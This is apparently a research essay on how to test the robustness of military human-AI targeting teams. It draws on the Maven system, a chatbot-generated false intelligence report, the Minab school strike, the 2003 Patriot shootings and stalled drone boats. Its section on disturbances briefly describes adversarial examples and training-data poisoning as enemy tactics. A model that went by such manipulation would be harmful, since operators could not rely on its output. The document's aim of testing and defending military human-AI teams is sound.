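# Robustness of human-AI teams under battlefield conditions

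## Human-AI teams in military use and what can disturb them

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to complete a task. In armed forces, the AI is usually a decision aid that detects, ranks, recommends or summarises, while a person makes the decision. Such teams now help to find targets, plan missions and write intelligence reports. A robust team keeps making correct decisions when the weather is bad, equipment breaks, the setting is new or an enemy tries to deceive it. Robustness is harder to establish for a team than for a machine alone, because the people and the software each change how the other behaves.

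The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters for rapid deployment, has such a team in its targeting cell. The cell uses a set of image-recognition models inside the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from Palantir. One of the corps's targeting officers described the process in mid-2023 in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. A satellite takes optical or radar images of an area. A vision model searches them for equipment such as missile launchers, towed guns and radars, and Maven shows the detections to the whole staff at once. Image analysts and an artillery intelligence officer then check each detection against criteria the commander has approved beforehand. These criteria cover which targets are most worth hitting, how good the information on them must be, and how to attack them. Detections that pass go to a digital workbench, where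 the staff rank them and send them to the artillery's fire-control software or to aircraft.

Part of the commander's judgement thus enters the chain as written criteria before the image is taken. Information also flows back to the developers, who improve later versions of the model using the analysts' decisions to accept or reject its detections.

This arrangement has spread beyond an experiment in one headquarters. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

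### Kinds of decision aid now in service

Maven is an example of what *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) calls an AI decision-support system. The paper defines such a system by six functions: it takes in data of all kinds, generates information for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares a common picture, and passes data directly to other military systems. Once a person approves a target, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit without anyone retyping them, which removes copying errors. This automated hand-over deserves a tester's attention because it probably also removes a chance for somebody else to look at the coordinates.

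Image recognition is the oldest part of Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to label drone footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

Other aids propose what to do about a target, and soldiers call such a proposal a course of action. Maven has a recommender that matches weapons and munitions to each target, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch how a more capable version would work. In their example, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for strike options. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian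 harm, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. Software that drafts whole plans for a headquarters is further off. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at US Army research and planning bodies, still describe it as a future capability.

Language models, which produce and summarise text, support intelligence work. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude. With image recognition, an analyst can compare a box on an image with the image itself, whereas a language model's wrong summary reads fluently and sometimes includes invented reasons. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such output can make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

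Semi-autonomous vehicles carry out part of a task while a person supervises. DefenseScoop reports that Northrop Grumman demonstrated a drone, Lumberjack, that detected targets autonomously through Maven. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons covers semi-autonomous weapons but not, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, aids that only recommend targets.

The boundaries between these kinds are blurring in practice. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems. Consolidation makes users' work easier, but one corrupted data feed could then reach the image analyst, the planner and the intelligence writer together, and their agreement would be poor evidence that any of them is right.

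### Four disturbances and where they enter

Adversarial interference is deliberate action by an enemy to make the machine or its users go wrong. The enemy can target the sensor with a decoy or false signal, corrupt the model's training data long before the battle, or teach the operator to ignore good advice or accept bad advice. One form is the adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. A model's average accuracy gives little protection because it is measured on cases that arrive by chance, while an enemy picks the cases on which the model fails.

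Sensing degrades when fog, damage, jamming or a broken link reduces or corrupts the data that reaches the model. The model may still produce detections that look as crisp on the screen as before. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, recounts that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed a vision algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and that developers then worked with them to improve it. This is encouraging, but it depended on soldiers noticing the problem and engineers being within reach. A link can also break later in the chain, between the person who approves a target and the unit that fires.

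Unfamiliar environments can disrupt the model even when every sensor works perfectly. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Formally, the training examples come from one joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and correct answers y, and the examples in the field come from another. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when snow covers a familiar launcher, and sometimes the correct answer changes for the same input, as when an enemy starts to mount rockets on ordinary civilian lorries. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, gives the example of a target-finding model that learned from older images and then has to search a new region. Armed forces can't solve this simply by collecting more data because, as CSET notes, data about combat are scarce.

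As operators and machines adapt to each other, the team gradually drifts away from what was tested. Developers retrain the model on the analysts' verdicts, while the analysts learn which detections they can accept with little checking. The Pentagon's AI chief described the operators' adaptation approvingly to Harper's audience, saying that they take the process and "they reconstruct it". Much of this change is improvement, but it becomes a problem when an operator and a machine settle into habits, or conventions, that work only with each other or only in the conditions where they formed.

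These disturbances also occur together. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, notes that forces most want autonomy where communications fail, and that current models are most dangerous in those same conditions, with no person able to intervene. Testing jamming and unfamiliar terrain separately would miss that combination.

### Why good parts can make an unreliable team

Reliance is whether an operator follows or overrides the machine's advice, while trust is what she feels or reports about the machine. An analyst who says she distrusts a model may still rely on it, accepting everything it flags because she has no time to check. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the machine's actual reliability in the conditions at hand. An operator who has rightly learned to accept most detections over open desert should check more of them over a city in winter, but she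 often has no sign that reliability has changed. According to ARI, performance outside the training data falls unpredictably and without warning. In 2022 the National Academies found that the US Defense Department had no system for telling operators how well a model suited the problem in front of them.

A model that has passed its tests and a skilled analyst can still form an unreliable team, because the model's output largely determines what the analyst looks at. She can reject a false detection, but she may never see a launcher that the model missed, since the tool saves her time largely by sparing her a search of the whole image. Bad conditions can also affect both partners at once. Haze that causes the model to make errors also makes the image harder for a person to read, so the human check may be weakest when the team needs it most.

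Teams may also have to work very fast. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of about twenty people did nothing else, and each decision needed only one person, they would have about 72 seconds for each decision. An analyst's score on an unhurried test does little to predict how well she would work at that speed.

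Rosen and Anderson-Samways add psychological risks. People over-trust automated output and check it less (automation bias), they more readily accept what they already expected, and with long use they may lose the skill to do the assessment unaided. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and calls it a myth that the primary risks of military AI reside in the technology itself. That seems too strong, because a model that fails silently has a technical fault, and operator training can't supply the missing warning. But the paper is right that fixing the model alone isn't enough to make the team robust.

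*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report, states that a team's performance cannot be broken down into the separate performances of its members. The committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform a person or machine working alone only if the people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. Each of these conditions describes a relation between the partners, so testing the model and the operator separately can miss a failure in any of them. The same is true of the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors after which the team's final decision is still correct, because it depends on the display, the workload and the habits of the pair.

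### Developmental and operational testing

In a developmental test, the developer checks a component against its specification under controlled conditions, for instance by running a vision model on labelled images it was not trained on. An operational test adds representative users, missions and threats. The National Academies illustrate the difference with a system for detecting eye disease in diabetics, which matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons its developers discovered only in the field.

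Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, is the closest thing to an operational test in the system's published history. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback tied to regular exercises, which progressed from basic simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers worked the whole chain, which a test of the vision model alone could not have covered. However, software developers took part in the exercises, which also helped build the system, and practice targets do not adapt or deceive.

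A test of a human-AI team should include engineers only if they will be with the team in the field. Some teams do have this support. For example, the Kentucky National Guard describes a five-person artillery element at an air base in Qatar that sat beside a Maven field representative and could recommend software changes. A trial with an engineer in the room represents that team fairly well, but it would overstate the performance of a unit that has to use the same software alone with its communications link jammed.

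### The research programme and its present state

The idea of AI as a teammate goes back at least to the 1990s. The National Academies' report brought the scattered work together into an agenda that considered the needs of the US Air Force. Its objectives included methods to design and test teams in conditions at or beyond the limits of the AI's competence, because the committee had found little research or guidance on how to keep teams performing under those conditions.

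The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had argued against the word "team" because it invites users to expect a colleague and leaves them misled and disappointed. He preferred terms such as "supertools", which keep the human in charge. The committee conceded that current systems fall well short of a good teammate, but it kept the term because it directs attention to interdependence. It denied that teammates must be equal in authority or ability. In its view, a rifle or a map helps a soldier but is not a team member, because it has no interdependent part in the work. For testers, the committee has the stronger argument, as long as nobody takes the word "team" as evidence that the machine will behave like a colleague.

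Research has grown quickly since then, though much of it concerns simpler teams than the one in the targeting cell. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers and sorts most of the studies in them into five types of team, which differ in how the members depend on each other, divide roles, lead and communicate. The most common arrangement was one person with one AI, and games were the most frequent application. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. They searched only for papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so the review leaves out relevant older work on automation.

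Interference and failure have received even less attention. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, note that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found mostly laboratory work and did not cover resilience or cybersecurity. No team in Hughes and Habli's sample had both several people and several AIs, but the XVIII Airborne Corps's cell does.

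## What failures in military use show should be tested

Published experiments seldom cover interference or failure, so a tester listing the ways a team can fail has to start with failures that have occurred in military use. It helps to treat each case as a chain of hand-overs, in which evidence goes to a machine, the machine's output to an operator, the operator's product to a commander, and the commander's order to a unit. At each hand-over, the tester asks what was received, what was passed on, and who could have noticed an error. Official inquiries have answered some of these questions. Many other answers come only from anonymous sources, some of whom contradict each other.

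### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. Many outlets retold the story within days, but their versions are not independent confirmation, and some introduced errors. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* described the ship as carrying nuclear arms, although CNN's sources had mentioned only components.

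According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the events began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. But a former senior official, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones, so a tester shouldn't assume that a government product makes fewer errors of this kind.

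The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, according to Ynetnews. This second use may have done as much harm as the original error. In a chat window, readers can see the question that prompted the claim and that a chatbot wrote it, but the finished report showed neither. Reformatting may also have removed words of doubt, although no public account describes how the chatbot phrased its answer.

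Accounts differ on what the analyst knew. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the analyst did not detect the error, while TechRadar says it is unclear whether the analyst knew. What to test depends on which account is right. An analyst who never opened the underlying intelligence lacked attention or time, whereas one who opened it and still believed the chatbot may have lacked the expertise to read a manifest. If the analyst had doubts and sent the report anyway, the problem is the unit's incentives, which a better display would not fix.

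It is also unclear who approved the report for release. Ynetnews places the analyst at Special Operations Command, while three senators, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, say its Pacific branch distributed the report. According to TechRadar, there is no information on which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

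Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered AI had produced its contents, and called the operation off. None of the accounts explains why they took a closer look. This is probably the most valuable missing fact in the case, because the late check is the only barrier known to have worked. It may have been a routine review before every boarding, in which case a tester can measure how often it works, or it may have been one officer's hunch, in which case the unit was lucky.

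The case also shows that the catch rate does not reflect how quickly a team catches an error. The team's final decision was correct despite the machine's error, so the episode counts as a catch, just as it would if the analyst had corrected the chatbot within a minute. A test should therefore record when the team caught each error and what had already happened by then.

CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the episode. An official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to rigorous verification.

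### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, carrying Bloomberg's reporting) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other counts reach about 180. The school stood next to an Iranian military compound, and ProPublica reports that open-source investigators soon found video indicating that a US-made Tomahawk missile was likely responsible. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but has not published its findings, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from leaks.

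Old data is the best-supported cause. According to Military Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to show the school. Bloomberg later reported that the investigators had found flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The two news organisations may have used some of the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but no press account has contradicted them on this point.

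The record was accurate until the use of the building changed. This failure does not fit any of the usual disturbances. Nothing public suggests that an enemy interfered, the sensors may have worked perfectly, and any model involved may have received data like its training data. A test plan that covered only attack, sensor loss, new terrain and drift would miss this failure.

The speed of the strikes may have made a final check harder. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Rechecking each target that day would have taken many people working in parallel. But because a building does not move, staff could have checked this one long before the war if it was already on a target list. The date it was added to the list is not public.

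The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on two central failures that the investigators found: staff missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and the military's systems did not exchange information. If that is right, a member of the wider team had caught the error, but the tool holding the warning did not pass it to the people who approved the strike. A test that scored each analyst separately would have missed this failure, because the analyst identified the site correctly.

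Linking the tools would probably have helped here, but linked tools would spread a stale record as readily as a warning. A test of a newly linked system should therefore include both.

AI's role in the strike remains disputed. Less than three weeks afterward, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon's investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the contributing causes. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data, though Gulf News notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head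 of Central Command, has said that forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because over-reliance on AI is itself a human error. If software copied an old record into a list of targets and an officer approved it without looking further, both "human error" and "over-reliance on AI" would describe what happened. Bloomberg's version deserves somewhat more weight because it describes what investigators concluded after months of work, but the report itself would be stronger evidence. The public still does not know whether an AI system proposed the school as a target or only ranked or displayed a target that people had listed earlier, or whether anyone verified the target by hand. No published finding shows that a model misread an image of the school.

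The staff whose job is to prevent civilian harm were another possible check. Crow, Warren and other Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary that the Army had stopped funding a data platform for this work and training on civilian protection. Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented casualties in Iran. A trial could address a version of this question. Two similar headquarters could work through the same target list containing planted errors, with a civilian-harm cell in only one of them, and the testers could count how many errors each headquarters stops.

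### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Official inquiries did report on an older case, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado in March, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. A Patriot battery combines a radar, missiles and a computer that classifies the objects the radar detects. The computer applied fixed rules and had not learned from examples, but the crew worked with it much as operators work with a modern decision aid.

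The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, traced the events that led to the loss of the Tornado. As the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for that class were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly, by answering a coded radio signal, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and included little about false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed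 if the crew had waited.

The crew could have learned that the computer was wrong from either the coded reply or the wider air picture, but both were missing at the same time. In a test that removed only one of them, the crew might have caught the error. Their training made the problem worse by encouraging automation bias.

In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a broader review of Patriot's performance. It set about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries had engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. With a ratio like that, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Let F be the number of friendly flights, M the number of missiles, a the chance that the system takes a friendly flight for a missile, and d the chance that it recognises a real one. The share of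 alarms that are false is then

aF / (aF + dM).

Suppose, for illustration, that the system recognises every missile (d = 1) and misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000. It would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. At one misclassified flight in 1,000, the share would be about four in five. A crew that trains on simulated raids full of enemy missiles sees a much smaller share of false alarms and learns that an alarm nearly always means an attack. The Defense Science Board made the related criticism that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators who had learned to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Testers should therefore set the proportion of friends to enemies as deliberately as they set the quality of the radar picture.

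### Drone boats that stopped

In the other three cases a person or a machine acted on false information, but a machine can also fail by not acting. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats had stopped during a US Navy test off California that May. The boats were running Lattice, a control system made by the defence company Anduril, and had automatically gone idle as a fail-safe after rejecting their inputs.

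Stopping is a sensible default for one boat in empty water, but a dozen boats drifting near other vessels are a collision hazard, and sailors warned afterwards of a risk to life. An operator can probably deal with one idle boat while the rest carry on. But boats that share software can fail together, and the operator then has to find the fault, warn nearby crews and restart the group, all at the same time.

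Anduril replied that such setbacks are a normal part of developing weapons and do not point to fundamental flaws in its technology. This is a reasonable point, because tests are meant to find faults, and a programme that never reports a failure may just be running easy tests. But the reply does not establish whether the team was safe, which depends on how soon the operators learned that the boats had rejected their inputs and whether they had a practised way to regain control.

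### Turning the cases into tests

In the ship, Minab and Patriot cases, somebody in the organisation probably had, or could have obtained, the information that would have corrected the mistake. Someone could have reread the intelligence on the manifest, an analyst had written a note about the school, and other units had more complete information about the airspace over Kuwait. These cases suggest a general test design in which testers plant an error at one link, place the correct information elsewhere in the organisation, and trace whether that information reaches the person who decides and how long it takes.

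Each row of the table is a hypothesis about how another team might fail, so it does not depend on settling every disputed fact of the original case.

| Failure | Link affected | Who could have caught it | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes a claim that its sources do not support (ship) | Evidence to analyst | The analyst, by opening the source | Ask about files that support no alarming conclusion, plant a false answer, and count how many analysts trace it |
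| AI formatting hides where a claim came from (ship) | Analyst to commander | The officer who releases the report | Show similar officers the same false claim as chat output or as a finished report, and compare how often they challenge it |
| The team catches an error only after forces have moved (ship) | Commander to unit | Operations staff | Record the time of each catch and the steps already taken |
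| An old record describes a site wrongly (Minab) | Database to target list | The database's owner or a target analyst | Change the use of some sites after the date of the record, and make newer images available |
| A warning stays in an unlinked tool (Minab) | One staff section to another | The analyst who wrote it or the approving officer | Enter a warning in one tool, run the approval in another, and see whether it arrives in time |
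| The machine classifies a friend as an enemy (Patriot) | Radar to crew | The crew or a neighbouring unit | Run long sessions of mostly friendly traffic with rare false alarms |
| Two safeguards fail together (Patriot) | Aircraft and headquarters to crew | Headquarters, through a backup channel | Remove the coded reply and the data link, first separately and then together |
| Many vehicles reject inputs and stop (drone boats) | Operator to machine | The remote operator or crews nearby | Make one vehicle, then several, reject commands in simulation, and time the warning and recovery |

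The testers should decide before a trial what result would count as a failure. When comparing chat output with a finished report, for example, they might decide that the report format is unsafe if officers challenge it noticeably less often. Each officer should see only one version, since anyone who has already rejected the claim in a chat window will recognise it in the report. The trial also needs true reports that look equally alarming. Otherwise an officer could earn a perfect score by rejecting everything, and in the field that would let real threats through.

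The column on who could have caught the error should list a person only if she had access to the correct information, time to use it and authority to stop the operation. Whoever wrote the note on the school may have had the information but not the time or authority. Testers can check all three by asking each participant, right after the trial, what was on her screen and whom she could have called.

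### What cases cannot tell a tester

Secrecy limits this evidence. By July, lawmakers were demanding the Pentagon's findings on the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, officials were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to sources in The Straits Times. The Pentagon had also put off an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A provision in the House defence bill would give a House committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but this may not help much because the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, even though officials have called it all but complete for months. The three senators have asked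 for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to examine both Minab and the ship with unrestricted access. Until somebody publishes such findings, the rows on those two cases rest mainly on anonymous sources.

Cases also become public because something went badly wrong or nearly did. If the Chinese ship had been carrying something dangerous, the same careless process would have looked like a success and nobody would have investigated it. Near misses rarely become public, as this one did. If similar errors did happen before, as CNN's sources say, there are other near misses the public doesn't know about, and they may have different causes.

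Such cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because that requires the number of errors and the number of decisions, and neither is public for AI-assisted intelligence. TechRadar reports the Pentagon's figure that more than 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. The handful of known errors can't be meaningfully compared with that total, because most of the prompts may have been office work and the figure does not show how many contributed to an intelligence report. The Patriot cases come closer to a usable rate, with two aircraft lost in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. However, many of the sorties may never have come within a battery's range, in which case the risk to those that did was higher.

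Even a failure rate would not show whether the AI made things worse, because the cases include no comparable staff working without it. People can also act on old records without software.

There is no public evidence that an enemy deceived the machine or its operators in any of these cases. This is weak reassurance, because a successful deception may never be recorded if its victims do not notice it. Testers therefore have to add deliberate attacks to the list, using their knowledge of how the systems work and what an enemy could reach.

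## Measuring the team instead of the machine alone

Testers who plant errors in a trial need a score that separates how good the machine is from how well the team uses it. Let a be the machine's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let r be the chance that the team's final decision is right when the machine is right, and c, the catch rate, the same chance when the machine is wrong. In every case the machine is either right or wrong, so

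team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·c.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an operator working alone decides correctly in 80% of cases. With the aid, she decides correctly in 95% of cases when the machine is right (r = 0.95) and catches 40% of its errors (c = 0.40). In clear weather the machine is right 90% of the time, so the team scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, well above her 0.80 alone. In fog, the machine's accuracy falls to 0.60 and the team's score to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73, so she would do better without the machine. To get the team back to 0.80 with r unchanged, she would have to raise her catch rate from 0.40 to (0.80 − 0.57) / 0.40 = 0.575.

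In the same example, whether the team looks better or worse depends on what a tester compares it with. In clear weather the team does slightly worse than the machine alone (89.5% against 90%), because in every 100 cases the operator changes 4.5 of the machine's right answers to wrong ones and corrects only 4 of its wrong ones. In fog the team does much better than the machine alone (73% against 60%) but worse than the operator alone. A trial therefore needs scores for the team, the machine alone and the operator alone in each condition.

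Rearranging the formula as c + a(r − c) shows how much the team's accuracy depends on the machine's. Each percentage point of accuracy the machine loses lowers the team's accuracy by r − c points, or 0.55 in the example. An operator who accepts everything has r = 1 and c = 0, so the team's accuracy falls as much as the machine's. If she ignored the machine, and its errors were unrelated to how hard a case was, r and c would be equal and the machine's accuracy would have no effect on the team's. These are only rough guides, because r and c usually change with the conditions too. Fog, for example, may hide the details an operator would use to correct the machine, and may also lower her unaided accuracy below 80%.

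A low catch rate may mean that the operator trusted the machine too much, or that the machine's errors fell mostly on cases anyone would find hard. Testers can check by giving those cases to similar operators without the aid. If the unaided group gets 45% of them right and the aided group 40%, the wrong advice did little harm. If the unaided group gets 75% right, the advice misled people who would otherwise have decided correctly.

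The formula also counts every error equally, although missing a launcher and attacking a friendly aircraft have very different consequences. When friendly traffic is as heavy as it was over Iraq in 2003, a crew could score well on overall accuracy and still shoot down friendly aircraft. It is safer to calculate r and c separately for real threats and for everything else.

### Reliance and time

Over-reliance is following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. If there are only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, the over-reliance rate is 1 − c and the under-reliance rate is 1 − r. With more than two answers, 1 − c can be higher than the over-reliance rate, because a planner may reject a bad plan and then choose another bad one. Testers should therefore record what the planner did with the advice as well as whether the final decision was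 right.

Time to decision runs from when the information reaches the team to when someone with authority commits to a decision, including time spent checking the machine. Recovery time runs from the start of a fault until the team's decisions return to a standard agreed before the trial, whether the team fixed the machine or went on without it. Separately recording when the team noticed the fault helps evaluators tell whether a slow recovery calls for a better warning or a better fallback.

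Reliance is hard to observe, as a large experiment on a national-security task shows. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from features of an aeroplane's shape whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aeroplanes, each partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

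Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

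However, a switch is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice from a source described as well tested. The advice was right only about half the time, so it contained no useful information, but participants had no obvious way to know that. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what makes people accept advice, but weaker evidence about whether they accept too much. An analysis in the appendix is more useful to a tester because it measures how often a switch turned a wrong answer into a right one. Among participants with low practice scores, the share of switches that did so rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

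In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3% of the rounds with wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the public. This is encouraging for military training, although the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. The cadets took the test three years later than the public and were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment includes practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill.

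Kahn and colleagues' results on under-reliance are harder to interpret. They report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadet analysis seems to include nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials, and the analysis includes 516. Since the advice was right about half the time, a 44.4% rejection rate, or 229 trials, would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten pieces of good advice. More likely, the analysis counted cadets who were already right, and so had no reason to switch, as having rejected the advice.

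The example shows why testers should count under-reliance only where the operator and the machine initially disagree. This requires the operator to answer before she sees the advice. Answering first may change what she does, since people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Analysts using Maven see the machine's detections first, so a test of such a team could keep that order and use a separate unaided group to estimate what the analysts would have decided without the machine.

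The cadets' results also show why a trust questionnaire can't replace observing how much people rely on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. A person's trust score also didn't predict whether they would follow wrong advice. However, the questions were about AI in general, such as whether it is exciting or sinister, and questions about the particular aid might predict more. Trust also changes with experience, so answers collected before a trial may be out of date by the end. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why operators behaved as they did, once a tester has recorded the behaviour.

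Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the result shows that the cadets paid attention to a label. Such labels can go out of date, because a model tested extensively over desert will still be described as "extensively tested" when it is used over snow.

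### The Air Force's experiments of 2025

The US Air Force has gone further than these surveys by testing AI tools with working battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The series of experiments is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then faced similar scenarios with new AI software, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Comparing each crew with its own baseline makes sense because crews differ in skill, but every crew used the software second, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Starting half the crews with the software would have removed this problem.

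DASH-2 took place in Las Vegas in July 2025 and DASH-3 that September. In each, six companies and one military team built the tools. The DASH-2 tools matched weapons to already identified targets. In DASH-3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on whole courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
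|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon system for a target | Draft a course of action |
| Time for the machine | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of the machine's options | On par with people | 97% viable for the best tool |
| Quality of people's options | No percentage reported | 48% viable |
| Quality of final decisions by people using the tools | No score reported | No score reported |

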